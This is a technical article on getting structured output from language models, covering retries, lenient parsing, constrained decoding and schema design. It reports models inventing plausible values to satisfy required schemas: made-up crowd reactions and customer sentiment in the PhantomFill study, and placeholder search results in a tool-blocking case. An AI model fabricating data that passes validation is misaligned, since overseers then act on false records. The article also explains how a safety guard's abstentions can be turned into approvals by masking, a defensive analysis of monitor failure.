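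The history contained no rejected outputs, so this experiment did not test retries, and the models were small and compressed to run on a laptop. Nakatsu and Wang were also testing their own design, which makes the decision in a separate call without the chat history. Neither model failed at any level with this design. When they included the history in that call, Llama failed in at most 4 of 20 runs but Gemma failed in at least 18, so a simpler format alone did not prevent failures in Gemma, the smaller model. For retries, the result is a reason to send the task, the schema and the error in a fresh, short prompt, without the rest of the conversation.

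*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's own failed attempt can mislead it. The paper tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate tool calls, the models put a 6% probability on one that was going to fail. Once that call and its error message were in the conversation, the probability of making the call again was 54%. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the prompt, and rewording the error message made almost no difference.

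When one of these models ran freely, telling it not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repeats. Deleting the failed attempt raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of failed calls, because the model always chose the most likely next token and so produced the same call from the same prompt. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong cut repeats to 16%, but the model didn't solve more tasks.

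Sampling with some randomness avoids identical replies. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Yuvraj Verma, 2026), a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of tasks when it tried again from only the original prompt, up to eight times, and 68.8% when it also saw its failed program and the test results. The test results had no measurable benefit over a bare notice that the program was wrong. Models that saw their last program reproduced it almost unchanged in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods solved about the same share of tasks.

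Larger models seem to make better use of their mistakes, though the evidence is thin. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), keeping the history of the failed attempt raised a stronger model's success on retries by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. However, the open-weight models in *Pigeonholing* (2026) tended to repeat wrong answers already in the conversation, and became more likely to do so as wrong answers accumulated.

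These studies mostly concern wrong programs, calls or answers. In a format error, the content may be fine, and a model that has to shorten a paragraph needs to see it. It therefore makes sense to show the model its old output in these cases. When the model chose the wrong action, a description of the error is probably better, at least for small models.

Even a retry with a clean prompt is not independent of the first attempt, because the task is equally hard the second time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of twenty coding requests. All ten models failed 44 of the chains on the first attempt. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been 0.2. After eight attempts by each model, 19 chains were still unsolved.

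Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a formula for retries that do worse than the first attempt. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

One company's coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the 81.2% if the retry success rate p₁ is 11.3%, but Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the match is guaranteed. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the prompt. However, another agent in the paper started afresh each time and still solved only 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, when independence predicted 86.7%, so hard tasks alone can produce a gap of this kind. The formula is useful for planning as long as a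 team takes p₁ from its own retry logs and not from its first-attempt success rate.

### Setting a limit and giving up

Retry limits vary widely. Narrative, whose platform runs agents for its customers, allows ten corrective retries, so a run that exhausts them makes eleven model calls. Narrative previously ended a run after a single validation failure. Ten retries is probably too many for most uses. In Yuvraj Verma's experiments, the first two retries produced about half of the gain from eight. The fourth attempt helped Haiku 4.5, but mainly because code fences had made the earlier attempts fail.

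Stopping early also makes sense if the same error recurs. In Amit Verma's study, GPT-4o-mini's one incomplete run repeatedly failed the same identifier check, although each error message gave the required pattern. At that point, trying a different model or asking a person is likely to be a better use of the money. More retries also give the model more chances to produce output that passes validation but is wrong, such as an invented value.

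The calling code has to check whether the retry loop produced a valid output. Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* describes a development kit that validates an agent's final output, prompts the agent again if the output doesn't match the schema, and returns an error once it reaches the retry limit. The sample code has one branch for a success that includes an output and another for the error `error_max_structured_output_retries`. Anthropic also documents a third outcome, in which the result is labeled "success" but the output is missing. This can happen when no output could satisfy the schema, for instance because its length limits contradict each other. Neither branch handles this case, so code copied from the sample would continue with no data and no error. A final branch that treats every other result as a failure would fix this.

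### How lenient parsing fails open

A pipeline can fail open before it reaches any fallback rule if the parser turns a malformed output into a valid one that permits the action. The clearest example is a parser that fills in default values.

Cline, a coding agent, has no fixed list of safe terminal commands. Instead, the model marks each command with a `requires_approval` flag. Suppose a developer builds a similar tool and declares the command in Pydantic like this:

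```python
class Command(BaseModel):
    command: str
    requires_approval: bool = False
```

The developer may have added `= False` because most commands are harmless and a missing flag kept causing retries. The tool asks a person if the flag is true and otherwise runs the command. Here is what happens to a command that deletes a database:

| What the model returns | What the code reads | Result |
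|---|---|---|
| `"requires_approval": true` | True | Asks a person |
| No flag | False, from the default | Runs |
| `"requiresApproval": true` | False, from the default | Runs |
| `"requires_approval": "no"` | False, converted from text | Runs |
| `"requires_approval": "only in production"` | Nothing valid | Error, then a retry |

In the third row, which is the worst case, the model's output includes a request for approval but misspells the field name. Pydantic ignores unrecognized fields unless the developer forbids them, and it sets the missing approval flag to its default value. Validation succeeds, and the command runs without the requested approval.

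Removing `= False` makes a missing flag an error. Changing it to `= True` makes a missing flag trigger a request for approval, which causes some interruptions but no retries. Either change also fixes the misspelled flag. Pydantic's strict mode does not help, because it turns off type conversion but still fills in defaults. The safest option is to have the code determine from the command itself whether it needs approval, since even a well-formed flag only shows how the working model classified its own command.

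A missing field isn't always dangerous. In *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that the model sets a `SafeToAutoRun` flag that the application never reads. The tool therefore asks about every command, even when the user has told it not to. This bug is obvious and harmless. Cline's tool policies have the opposite default. A tool the developer leaves out of the list is enabled and runs without approval, and the documentation advises setting a policy for any tool that needs review.

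Anthropic recommends optional fields for information that may not exist, since a model can't extract a phone number from a letter that doesn't contain one. A flag that controls whether an action runs shouldn't be optional, because code will act on its absence.

Type conversion is usually less dangerous than filling in default values. Unless configured otherwise, Pydantic accepts the text "123" as the number 123. According to Pydantic's *Conversion Table*, it also reads "no", "off", "n" and "0" as false, and rejects text that isn't on its list. Pydantic's documentation describes conversion as useful for web addresses and environment variables, where values arrive as text. Homemade checks are riskier because Python treats any non-empty text as true. A line such as `if reply["safe_to_run"]:` runs the command even when the model has written `"false"` in quotation marks.

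A parser that ignores extra fields can discard a condition the model attached to an action. If the agent proposes a refund of 40 and adds `"condition": "after the parcel comes back"`, and the parser drops the unknown field, the pipeline pays the refund immediately. Even if the model was wrong to invent the field, the remaining object no longer describes what it proposed. According to Pyrefly, a type checker for Python, Pydantic models allow extra fields by default, so developers have to turn this off themselves.

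A parser that takes the first JSON object in a reply can also pick the wrong one. The agent might write, "The customer asked for `{"amount": 400}`, but the policy allows `{"amount": 40}`." Using the first object would pay the customer ten times what the policy allows. Taking the last object would work here but fail if the agent ended by quoting the customer's message. A customer who knows the rule could put an object in the message and hope the agent repeats it. It is safer to treat a reply with two candidate objects as malformed.

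Repair can also change the meaning of a truncated reply. Some repair code closes open brackets, so `{"command": "drop_table", "requires_app` becomes a valid object with no approval flag, and the flag then defaults to false. A cut in the middle of a number is even harder to spot, because it can turn a refund of 400 into 40, or a spending limit of 1000 into 100. The provider's response normally shows whether the model hit its length cap, and code should check this before attempting a repair.

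### Strict validation and tolerant repair

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) argues against repairing JSON at all. The system it describes, which runs agents over long periods, has the model write XML, which marks each piece of data with named tags, and checks the result against a formal schema. Output that doesn't conform goes back to the model with the error message. Brady objects that repair rules "accumulate as special cases and silently accept drift in output format". For example, a model might gradually start writing `needs_approval` for `requires_approval`. Tolerant code would accept both until the model used a third name that the code didn't recognize, which would trigger the default.

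This is a good argument for strict schemas but a weak one for XML, because validating against a JSON Schema can give the same yes-or-no result. Brady also says that models often produce JSON with missing commas and unescaped quotation marks. That may have been true of the models Springdrift used, but Amit Verma found almost no such errors. Brady's paper describes one deployment with one operator over 23 days and doesn't compare XML with JSON. Even Springdrift cleans up each response before validating it, so the disagreement is about how much repair to allow.

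A strict format does not make the whole system fail closed either. Springdrift checks incoming messages for attempts to hijack the model. If the model call used for this check fails, the system treats the result as inconclusive and continues. It alerts the operator after three failures in a row.

Repairing malformed outputs is useful mainly because it avoids retries. In Amit Verma's data, 75.7% of first attempts were valid as written, and removing code fences would have raised this to 85.8%. Without that repair, Haiku 4.5 needs at least two calls for every step, and each failed reply makes the next prompt longer. Repair can also expose the real violation, which makes the error message more useful. Where every malformed output leads to a block, repair also leaves fewer customers waiting for refunds.

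The risk depends on what the repair changes:

| Repair | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|
| Remove a fence or surrounding prose | No, if the reply contains exactly one object |
| Convert `"40"` to `40` | Rarely |
| Drop an unknown field | Yes, if it contains a condition or a misspelled flag |
| Close a truncated object | Yes, it may shorten a number or lose a field |
| Fill in a missing field | Yes, the code supplies part of the decision |

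A sensible compromise is to tolerate extra wrapping but check the contents strictly. The code removes the fence, rejects unknown and missing fields, and bases any retry message on what it finds inside. It should also log the original reply so that someone can see when a model's format begins to drift. How much repair is acceptable depends on the action. A wrong tag on a support ticket costs a couple of dollars, so converting types or filling in a missing category is reasonable. For a $50,000 payment, the code should send any output with a problem beyond a stray fence back to the model or to a person.

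## How constrained decoding changes the failures

Constrained decoding excludes, at each step, every token that would break the schema. This prevents most malformed outputs, whereas repair and retries deal with them after the model has written them. It removes code fences, stray prose and invalid values, but it can also remove a useful warning, because a guard that would have written "I cannot tell" has to return a verdict instead.

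### How it works

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one, and repeating. Constrained decoding adds several steps:

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar or a finite automaton. An automaton, as Dang and Ermon (2026) define it in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, has a set of states, a starting state, one or more accepting states, and rules for which tokens lead from one state to another.
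2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of the state that the text has reached.
3. It looks up which tokens can legally come next. After `{"verdict": "`, for example, only `allow` and `deny` can.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. (In practice it sets their raw scores to minus infinity, which has the same effect, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.)
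5. It renormalizes the remaining probabilities, which means scaling them up so that they add to 1.
6. The model samples a token from these new probabilities, and the software returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

If the model originally gave token v the probability p(v), the new probability q(v) is:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is legal, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all the legal tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. If Z is close to 1, the model was going to follow the schema anyway, so the mask changes almost nothing. If Z is 0.1, the mask makes every legal token ten times as likely.

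### How an abstention becomes an approval

Suppose the shop's guard receives a refund request with contradictory evidence about the delivery. Without constrained decoding, it has a 90% chance of responding in prose that it can't decide, a 6% chance of returning "allow" and a 4% chance of returning "deny". The code can't parse the prose, so it treats the response as an error.

With a mask, the reply has to start with `{`, which rules out the prose. Z is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so the chance of "allow" becomes 0.06/0.10, or 60%, and the chance of "deny" becomes 40%. Here is what happens to 1,000 such requests:

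| Method | "Allow" | "Deny" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no mask | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Up to three retries from a clean prompt, no mask | 206 | 138 | 656 |
| Mask | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The mask raises the number of refunds paid from 60 to 600 if the shop fails closed and doesn't retry, and lowers it from 960 to 600 if the shop fails open. Either way, the error count drops to zero, so a team watching that count would think the guard had improved. The result is even worse if the guard always picks the most likely token, a common setting for classifiers, because it then returns "allow" all 1,000 times.

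An obvious fix is to add a legal escape value, such as "cannot_tell", that lets the guard decline to rule, and to have the code hold the refund when it appears. This helps only if the guard uses the value. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. For 200 requests, none of the ten available tools was suitable, so the right answer was "None", which the prompt mentioned and the grammar permitted.

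Compared with free generation, the constraint clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language. The largest drop was for the smallest model in English, from 65.0% to 35.5%. On 200 matching requests that did need a tool, the constraint raised the share of correct choices in every combination. It made the models more likely to name a tool whether or not one was needed, so a developer who tested only requests that needed a tool would miss the drop in correct abstentions.

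In an exploratory analysis, Lee found no relationship between the loss and the probability removed by the mask when the mask removed less than about 48%. Above that threshold, the loss grew steeply as the mask removed more. The imaginary guard, at 90%, is well above the threshold. The effect may be weak in frontier models, because Lee tested small models and the largest of them showed a much smaller loss in English and no clear change in Korean.

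Masking one token at a time can also change the odds between legal answers. Suppose the guard is equally likely to start its verdict with "allow" or "deny", but nine times out of ten it would continue "allow" as "allow if a manager agrees". That isn't a legal value, so after "allow" the mask permits only the closing quotation mark. The guard therefore returns an unconditional "allow" half the time. If a retry loop instead regenerated the whole output until it was valid, the guard would return "allow" only about 9% of the time (0.05 out of 0.55), because most attempts that began with "allow" would fail validation.

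*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this gap between masking and repeated sampling as a distortion of the model's distribution. Correcting it exactly would require knowing how likely the model is to end up with a valid output after each possible next token, which is impractical for complicated constraints.

A team that runs its own model can recover some of the lost warning by recording Z. If Z is 0.1 at the first token, the guard was probably about to write something other than a verdict, and the code can treat the verdict as missing. But Z is also low when the model would have put a code fence around a good verdict, which was the most common fault in Amit Verma's data.

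### What it guarantees

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states the guarantee narrowly. It covers which tokens the decoder can emit, not whether the output ever ends or is correct. Applied to the failures described at the start, that gives:

| Failure | Still possible with constrained decoding? |
|---|---|
| Prose, code fence or broken syntax | No |
| Wrong type or unlisted value | No, if the schema states the rule and the decoder supports it |
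| Missing field | Only if the schema makes the field optional |
| Truncated reply | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes |
| Broken cross-field rule | Usually |
| Wrong value in the right format | Yes |

Constrained decoding doesn't prevent truncation, because the mask limits which tokens the model can write but not how many. A model can get stuck repeating itself inside a text field, where almost every token is legal, until it reaches the length cap. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation* notes that this happens with JSON schemas too, and more often with smaller models. A hosted model may also return a refusal instead of the object, so code should check why the reply ended before parsing it.

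In Dang and Ermon's experiments, a grammar fully enforced the cross-field rules of one puzzle but not those of another. In a four-by-four Sudoku, their automaton enforced the shape of the grid and the digits already filled in, but not the rule that every row, column and box must contain all four digits, because that would have required an exponentially larger automaton. Every output satisfied the constraint, yet the model Dream-7B still got 7.6% of the puzzles wrong. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the automaton could include the complete rule, and the same model's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. It makes sense to put every rule that the schema language and decoder can handle, such as a maximum refund, into the schema and to check the rest in ordinary code.

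A constraint can also block an action the agent needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) investigates a production agent that stopped using its tools when developers also required its answer to follow a JSON schema. The paper traces the cause through SGLang, a program for running models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with `<`, and the mask for the schema excluded that character in every state inspected, so the model could not call a tool even when the developer's settings required it to.

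The agents still returned valid JSON. One model filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and another returned empty lists. A guard that has to look up an order before giving a verdict could similarly return a correctly formatted verdict without doing the lookup. Li and colleagues fixed the problem by applying the schema only to the final answer, after the model had finished its tool calls. The code should also confirm that the lookup took place.

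### Valid outputs with wrong contents

Constrained decoding works best when a model knows the answer but gets the format wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Each model did every task without a constraint and with each of two constrained-decoding libraries, Outlines and XGrammar. Eight of the 70 unconstrained outputs broke their schema, compared with none under either library.

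The contents also improved. Under XGrammar, the average content score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.771 to 0.986 out of 1. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", and the constraint led them to write the correct numbers.

Most of the remaining errors were about meaning. One task called for a web search and an email, but its schema accepted a list with only one call. The smallest Qwen model made only the search call, with or without a constraint. The small Llama model made both calls under XGrammar and received a full score, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

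Chavan also measured how much time constrained decoding adds. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema, depending on the model, and took 19.5 seconds in the slowest case. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models. A guard that always uses the same schema needs to compile it only once. But if a pipeline builds a new schema for each request, compilation could use up most of a thirty-second time limit and cause the missing verdict that constrained decoding was supposed to prevent.

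Two other papers give enough detail to show what happened to the malformed outputs. Dang and Ermon worked with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Their method samples from the valid sequences as a whole, because masking each position separately can still produce invalid text. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that takes its first character from ".1" and its second from "1." writes "..". They tested the method on 1,351 requests from the "live" part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls.

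Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested ordinary models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The main experiment had three models answer 1,000 synthetic problems in five output modes, for a total of 15,000 outputs. A second experiment asked one model to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema:

| Test | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
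|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (Dream-7B), prompt only | 63.9% | 22.8% | 13.3% |
| Tool calls (Dream-7B), enforced | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Synthetic problems, prompt only | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Synthetic problems, enforced | 11.0% | 88.9% | 0% |
| Calendar entries, prompt only | 91.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Calendar entries, enforced | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |

In the tool-call test, constrained decoding reduced the share of invalid outputs by 13.3 percentage points. The share of correct calls rose by 7.6 points, and the share of valid but wrong calls rose by 5.7. This is a mixed result for a pipeline that can retry or ask a person when validation fails, because those wrong calls no longer raise an error.

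Some of the wrong calls would do little harm. When a user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park in Mariposa, California, the scorer rejected the call because the location included the park's name. In a more worrying case, a user asked only for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode, and the model also set the fan to high and the temperature to 24 degrees. Both settings were legal, so no grammar could have excluded them.

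On Ray's synthetic problems, enforcement replaced nearly all of the detectable failures with wrong answers that passed validation. Averaged across the three models, a pipeline that blocked invalid outputs would have acted on wrong answers 49.5% of the time without enforcement and 88.9% of the time with it. But one model, SmolLM2, was so bad at writing JSON unaided that enforcement raised its accuracy.

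The calendar result is harder to explain, because the model's JSON was valid every time even without enforcement. Nearly all of the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as a valid 180-minute entry for a requested 30-minute meeting with Leo. If the decoder had permitted the text the model would have written on its own, the mask should have made little difference. The decoder's grammar may have been stricter than the validator. JSON Schema accepts an object's fields in any order and with any spacing, while a decoder may fix both. Ray does not test this explanation. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about frontier models, but the result is a good reason to compare performance with and without enforcement before switching it on.

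### Provider modes and rejected schemas

The large providers offer constrained decoding as a setting. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026, OpenAI's Structured Outputs, Google's response schema and Anthropic's JSON outputs all compiled the developer's schema into a grammar. OpenAI's documentation warned that this made the first request with a new schema slower.

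Each provider supported only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic rejected schemas above a certain complexity and recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of its own kind. Google warned that it might reject very large or deeply nested schemas. OpenAI's strict mode makes every field required, which can lead the model to invent a value when it has no information.

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from the three companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting data from 35 PDFs. The models produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts when the schema was in the prompt, but in only 77 when they used the providers' structured modes.

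Most of this drop came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected in structured mode. With the prompt alone, 26 of 42 résumé attempts had succeeded. A 369-field schema for company financial reports produced no valid output in either mode. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a very large grammar may exceed a provider's limits. They also point out that a constrained model running out of room cannot skip a field and close the object early.

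Enforcement had mixed effects on the schemas that the providers accepted. With enforcement, GPT-5 got 70.0% of the fields in credit agreements right, down from 86.9%. GPT-5.2 got 51.0% right on research papers, which need long lists of citations, up from 6.2%. Newer models have since replaced all six, and providers can change their limits, so a team should test its own schemas on the model it plans to use.

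A rejected schema is easy to notice because the provider returns an error for every request that uses it, before the model writes anything. But if the application then retries without the schema, it gets ordinary text back, and later code can no longer rely on receiving valid JSON. The shop's guard is unlikely to run into these limits because its schema has one field and two or three values, while a proposal from an agent with hundreds of tools is much more likely to.

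### Whether formats harm reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes models worse at reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested JSON, XML and YAML. It found that format restrictions significantly reduced reasoning performance and that stricter ones reduced it more, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained models was unfair. *Capacity, Not Format* also cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

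In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of lower accuracy, the instruction to use a format and the decoder that enforces it. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

Models given a format tended to write less, which may explain the loss in accuracy. In 71% of comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the length changed most.

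Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. One of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. On competition mathematics, enforced XML cut its accuracy from 88.9% to about 30%. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder that an XML validator would accept, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

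Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that a mask cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose that the prompt, the required format and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the correct answer is legal. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask. With a mask, the probability becomes:

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

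Each Z is the share of probability on legal tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the result is at least P. In experiments with matched prompts, constrained models generally did at least as well as unconstrained ones. The gains were largest, up to 17.4 points, when the schema included facts about the answer, such as a required length of exactly eight letters.

The proof is correct, but it is less relevant to guards than it seems. If "deny" was the right verdict in the earlier example, the mask raises the chance of a correct answer from 4% to 40%, as the formula predicts, but it also raises the chance of a wrong "allow" from 6% to 60%. The proof treats an unreadable answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, whereas in a pipeline that fails closed, a wrong "allow" is far worse than an error. If the right answer was that the guard could not tell, no legal output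 is correct, so the proof's condition about the correct answer fails and accuracy falls from 90% to zero.

*The Format Tax* likewise warns against applying its results to function calling, where a schema limits which answers a model can give as well as how they are formatted. The tool-call study found large losses of correct abstentions in that setting. The evidence suggests that enforcing JSON does little harm to the reasoning of recent commercial models, and that limiting them to a short list of answers is the greater risk.

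### Reasoning before the constrained part

Both sides of this dispute recommend letting the model reason freely first and constraining only the final answer. There are several ways to do this:

- Two calls. The model answers in ordinary text, and a second call converts the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. It roughly doubles the number of tokens.
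- Hidden reasoning. The model thinks in a scratchpad before it writes its structured answer. This improved 43 of the 72 comparisons but made 11 worse.
- A switch partway through. The model writes freely until it produces a particular token, which turns the mask on. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.
- A reasoning field. The schema includes a text field for the explanation, placed before the answer.

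In a small test by Ray with four models, an enforced schema that contained only the answer gave 26.8% correct results. Adding a field for a short explanation raised this to 36.5%, and solving the problem before applying the schema raised it to 40.7%. (Ray also reports that late formatting preserved the full 91.5% on the calendar task, but that figure comes from reformatting the answers the model had already given, so it could hardly have been lower.)

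Field order matters because a model writes from left to right. If `verdict` comes before `reason`, the guard writes its explanation too late to change the verdict. Field names can also influence the answer. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each name before its value, so the name is part of the context for the value. A guard may not give consistent answers to `is_safe` and `needs_review`, so it is worth testing both.

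Putting the reasoning before the verdict does not by itself let a guard abstain. The guard can write that the delivery records conflict, then return "allow" in a final field that accepts only "allow" or "deny". Staff can check the written reasoning if someone disputes the refund, but the code reads only the verdict. The final field therefore still needs an escape value if the refund is to wait for a person.

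## Invented values that satisfy a required schema

Many schemas have no value, such as null, that the model can use when the input lacks the information for a required field. The model can then either break the format and fail validation or invent a value and pass. An invented value raises no error, so the code's rule for failing open or closed never applies. In a pipeline that processes refunds, for example, whether a refund goes through would depend on what the model made up.

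OpenAI warns in its guide to structured outputs that its models always try to follow the schema and can make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice schema when there was no invoice, despite an instruction to leave the fields at their defaults. The developer saw this in OpenAI's web playground and couldn't reproduce it through the API.

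### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models do this. The main test used 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and personal finance. Each model saw a post and its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies. It then had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific answer was an invention, so a short program could score the JSON without judging what it said. (A language model scored the prose answers.)

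Thirteen models answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

- Prose, in two to four sentences.
- JSON with an escape value. Fields with a fixed list of values also accepted `insufficient_evidence`, and the other fields accepted null.
- JSON with required fields and no escape value. The model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote.

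This is the percentage of answers that contained an invented reaction, starting with the models that invented least in prose (B stands for billion parameters):

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
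| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 changed the most between answer formats. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required and had no escape value. It said that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. "Mixed" may have been the closest option on a list without "unknown", but that doesn't justify inventing the themes.

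When fields were required, the smallest Claude model, Haiku, always refused and the largest, Opus, usually did, but the mid-sized Sonnet invented a reaction 90% of the time. So size doesn't explain the results. Usman attributes the differences to training, which is plausible, but the study didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination". The table supports this for GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, for Gemma 4 E4B and Mistral. But seven of the thirteen models already invented reactions in at least 92% of their prose answers, so the format could hardly increase their rates. Haiku invented reactions less often when the fields were required.

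Telling the model not to invent anything is not a reliable fix. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the five other models that Usman tried. It worked on Phi-4, which filled every field with null, although the schema did not allow nulls. This part of the study had only ten trials per model, but a team that moves a prompt from prose to JSON should test its instructions again.

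The jump from 1 in 40 to 40 in 40 is far too large to be chance. The exact rates are less certain because most cells have 40 trials, so even Haiku's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Usman worked alone, wrote the test items, and covered only two subjects, both in English. The commercial models ran through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four models, and there seems to be no direct replication yet on these or newer models.

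The percentages in the table cover only questions with no answer, so they don't measure how often models invent values in ordinary work. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting data that was present in the source. Every model passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The wrong values presumably include misreadings as well as inventions. Having the provider enforce the schema changed value accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points for three models tested on audio material.

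### Closed lists and text fields

Usman's second test used 20 customer-support tickets. Each listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but where the customer's words should have been, it said that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with an escape value, and invented something on every ticket when the fields were required. The breakdown by field shows where the inventions were:

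| Required field | Type | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List of texts | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the quote field, but the sentiment field didn't allow a similar entry, so the model guessed. For a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, it reported that the customer was "frustrated".

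That may well have been true, but the record looks exactly like one based on a real call. Code also tends to act on values from closed lists, because they are easy to compare. If the shop's guard has to report a delivery as `delivered` or `lost` and the carrier's record is missing, either answer is a guess, and a guess of `lost` triggers a refund.

A model may fill a required text field with a phrase such as "no quote available". A person would understand this, but a validator that only checks for text accepts it as a quote, and a dashboard may print it as the customer's words. An order number of "unknown" would pass the same kind of check. The developer still has to decide how the model should mark a missing value and make the code check for that mark.

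Usman suggests using a program to flag every required field that has a fixed list of values but no escape option such as "unknown". The check takes little effort to run before a release, and Usman says it would have caught every schema in the study that led to invented values 100% of the time.

None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet refused to fill in any of the 20 under the required schema, although it had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. Perhaps making up what one customer said is more obviously wrong than making up a summary of a crowd's reactions. A model's behavior on one schema doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't general caution.

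### Honest refusals that look like crashes

When Haiku refused, it wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. A JSON parser reports this as a syntax error, just as it would a stray code fence. Anyone who watched only the error rate would see Haiku fail on every post and GPT-5.5 succeed on every post, and might switch to GPT-5.5 even though it was inventing values.

Usman calls this the "refusal tax". In the test with posts, GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination of model and format that produced no invented values and no format errors.

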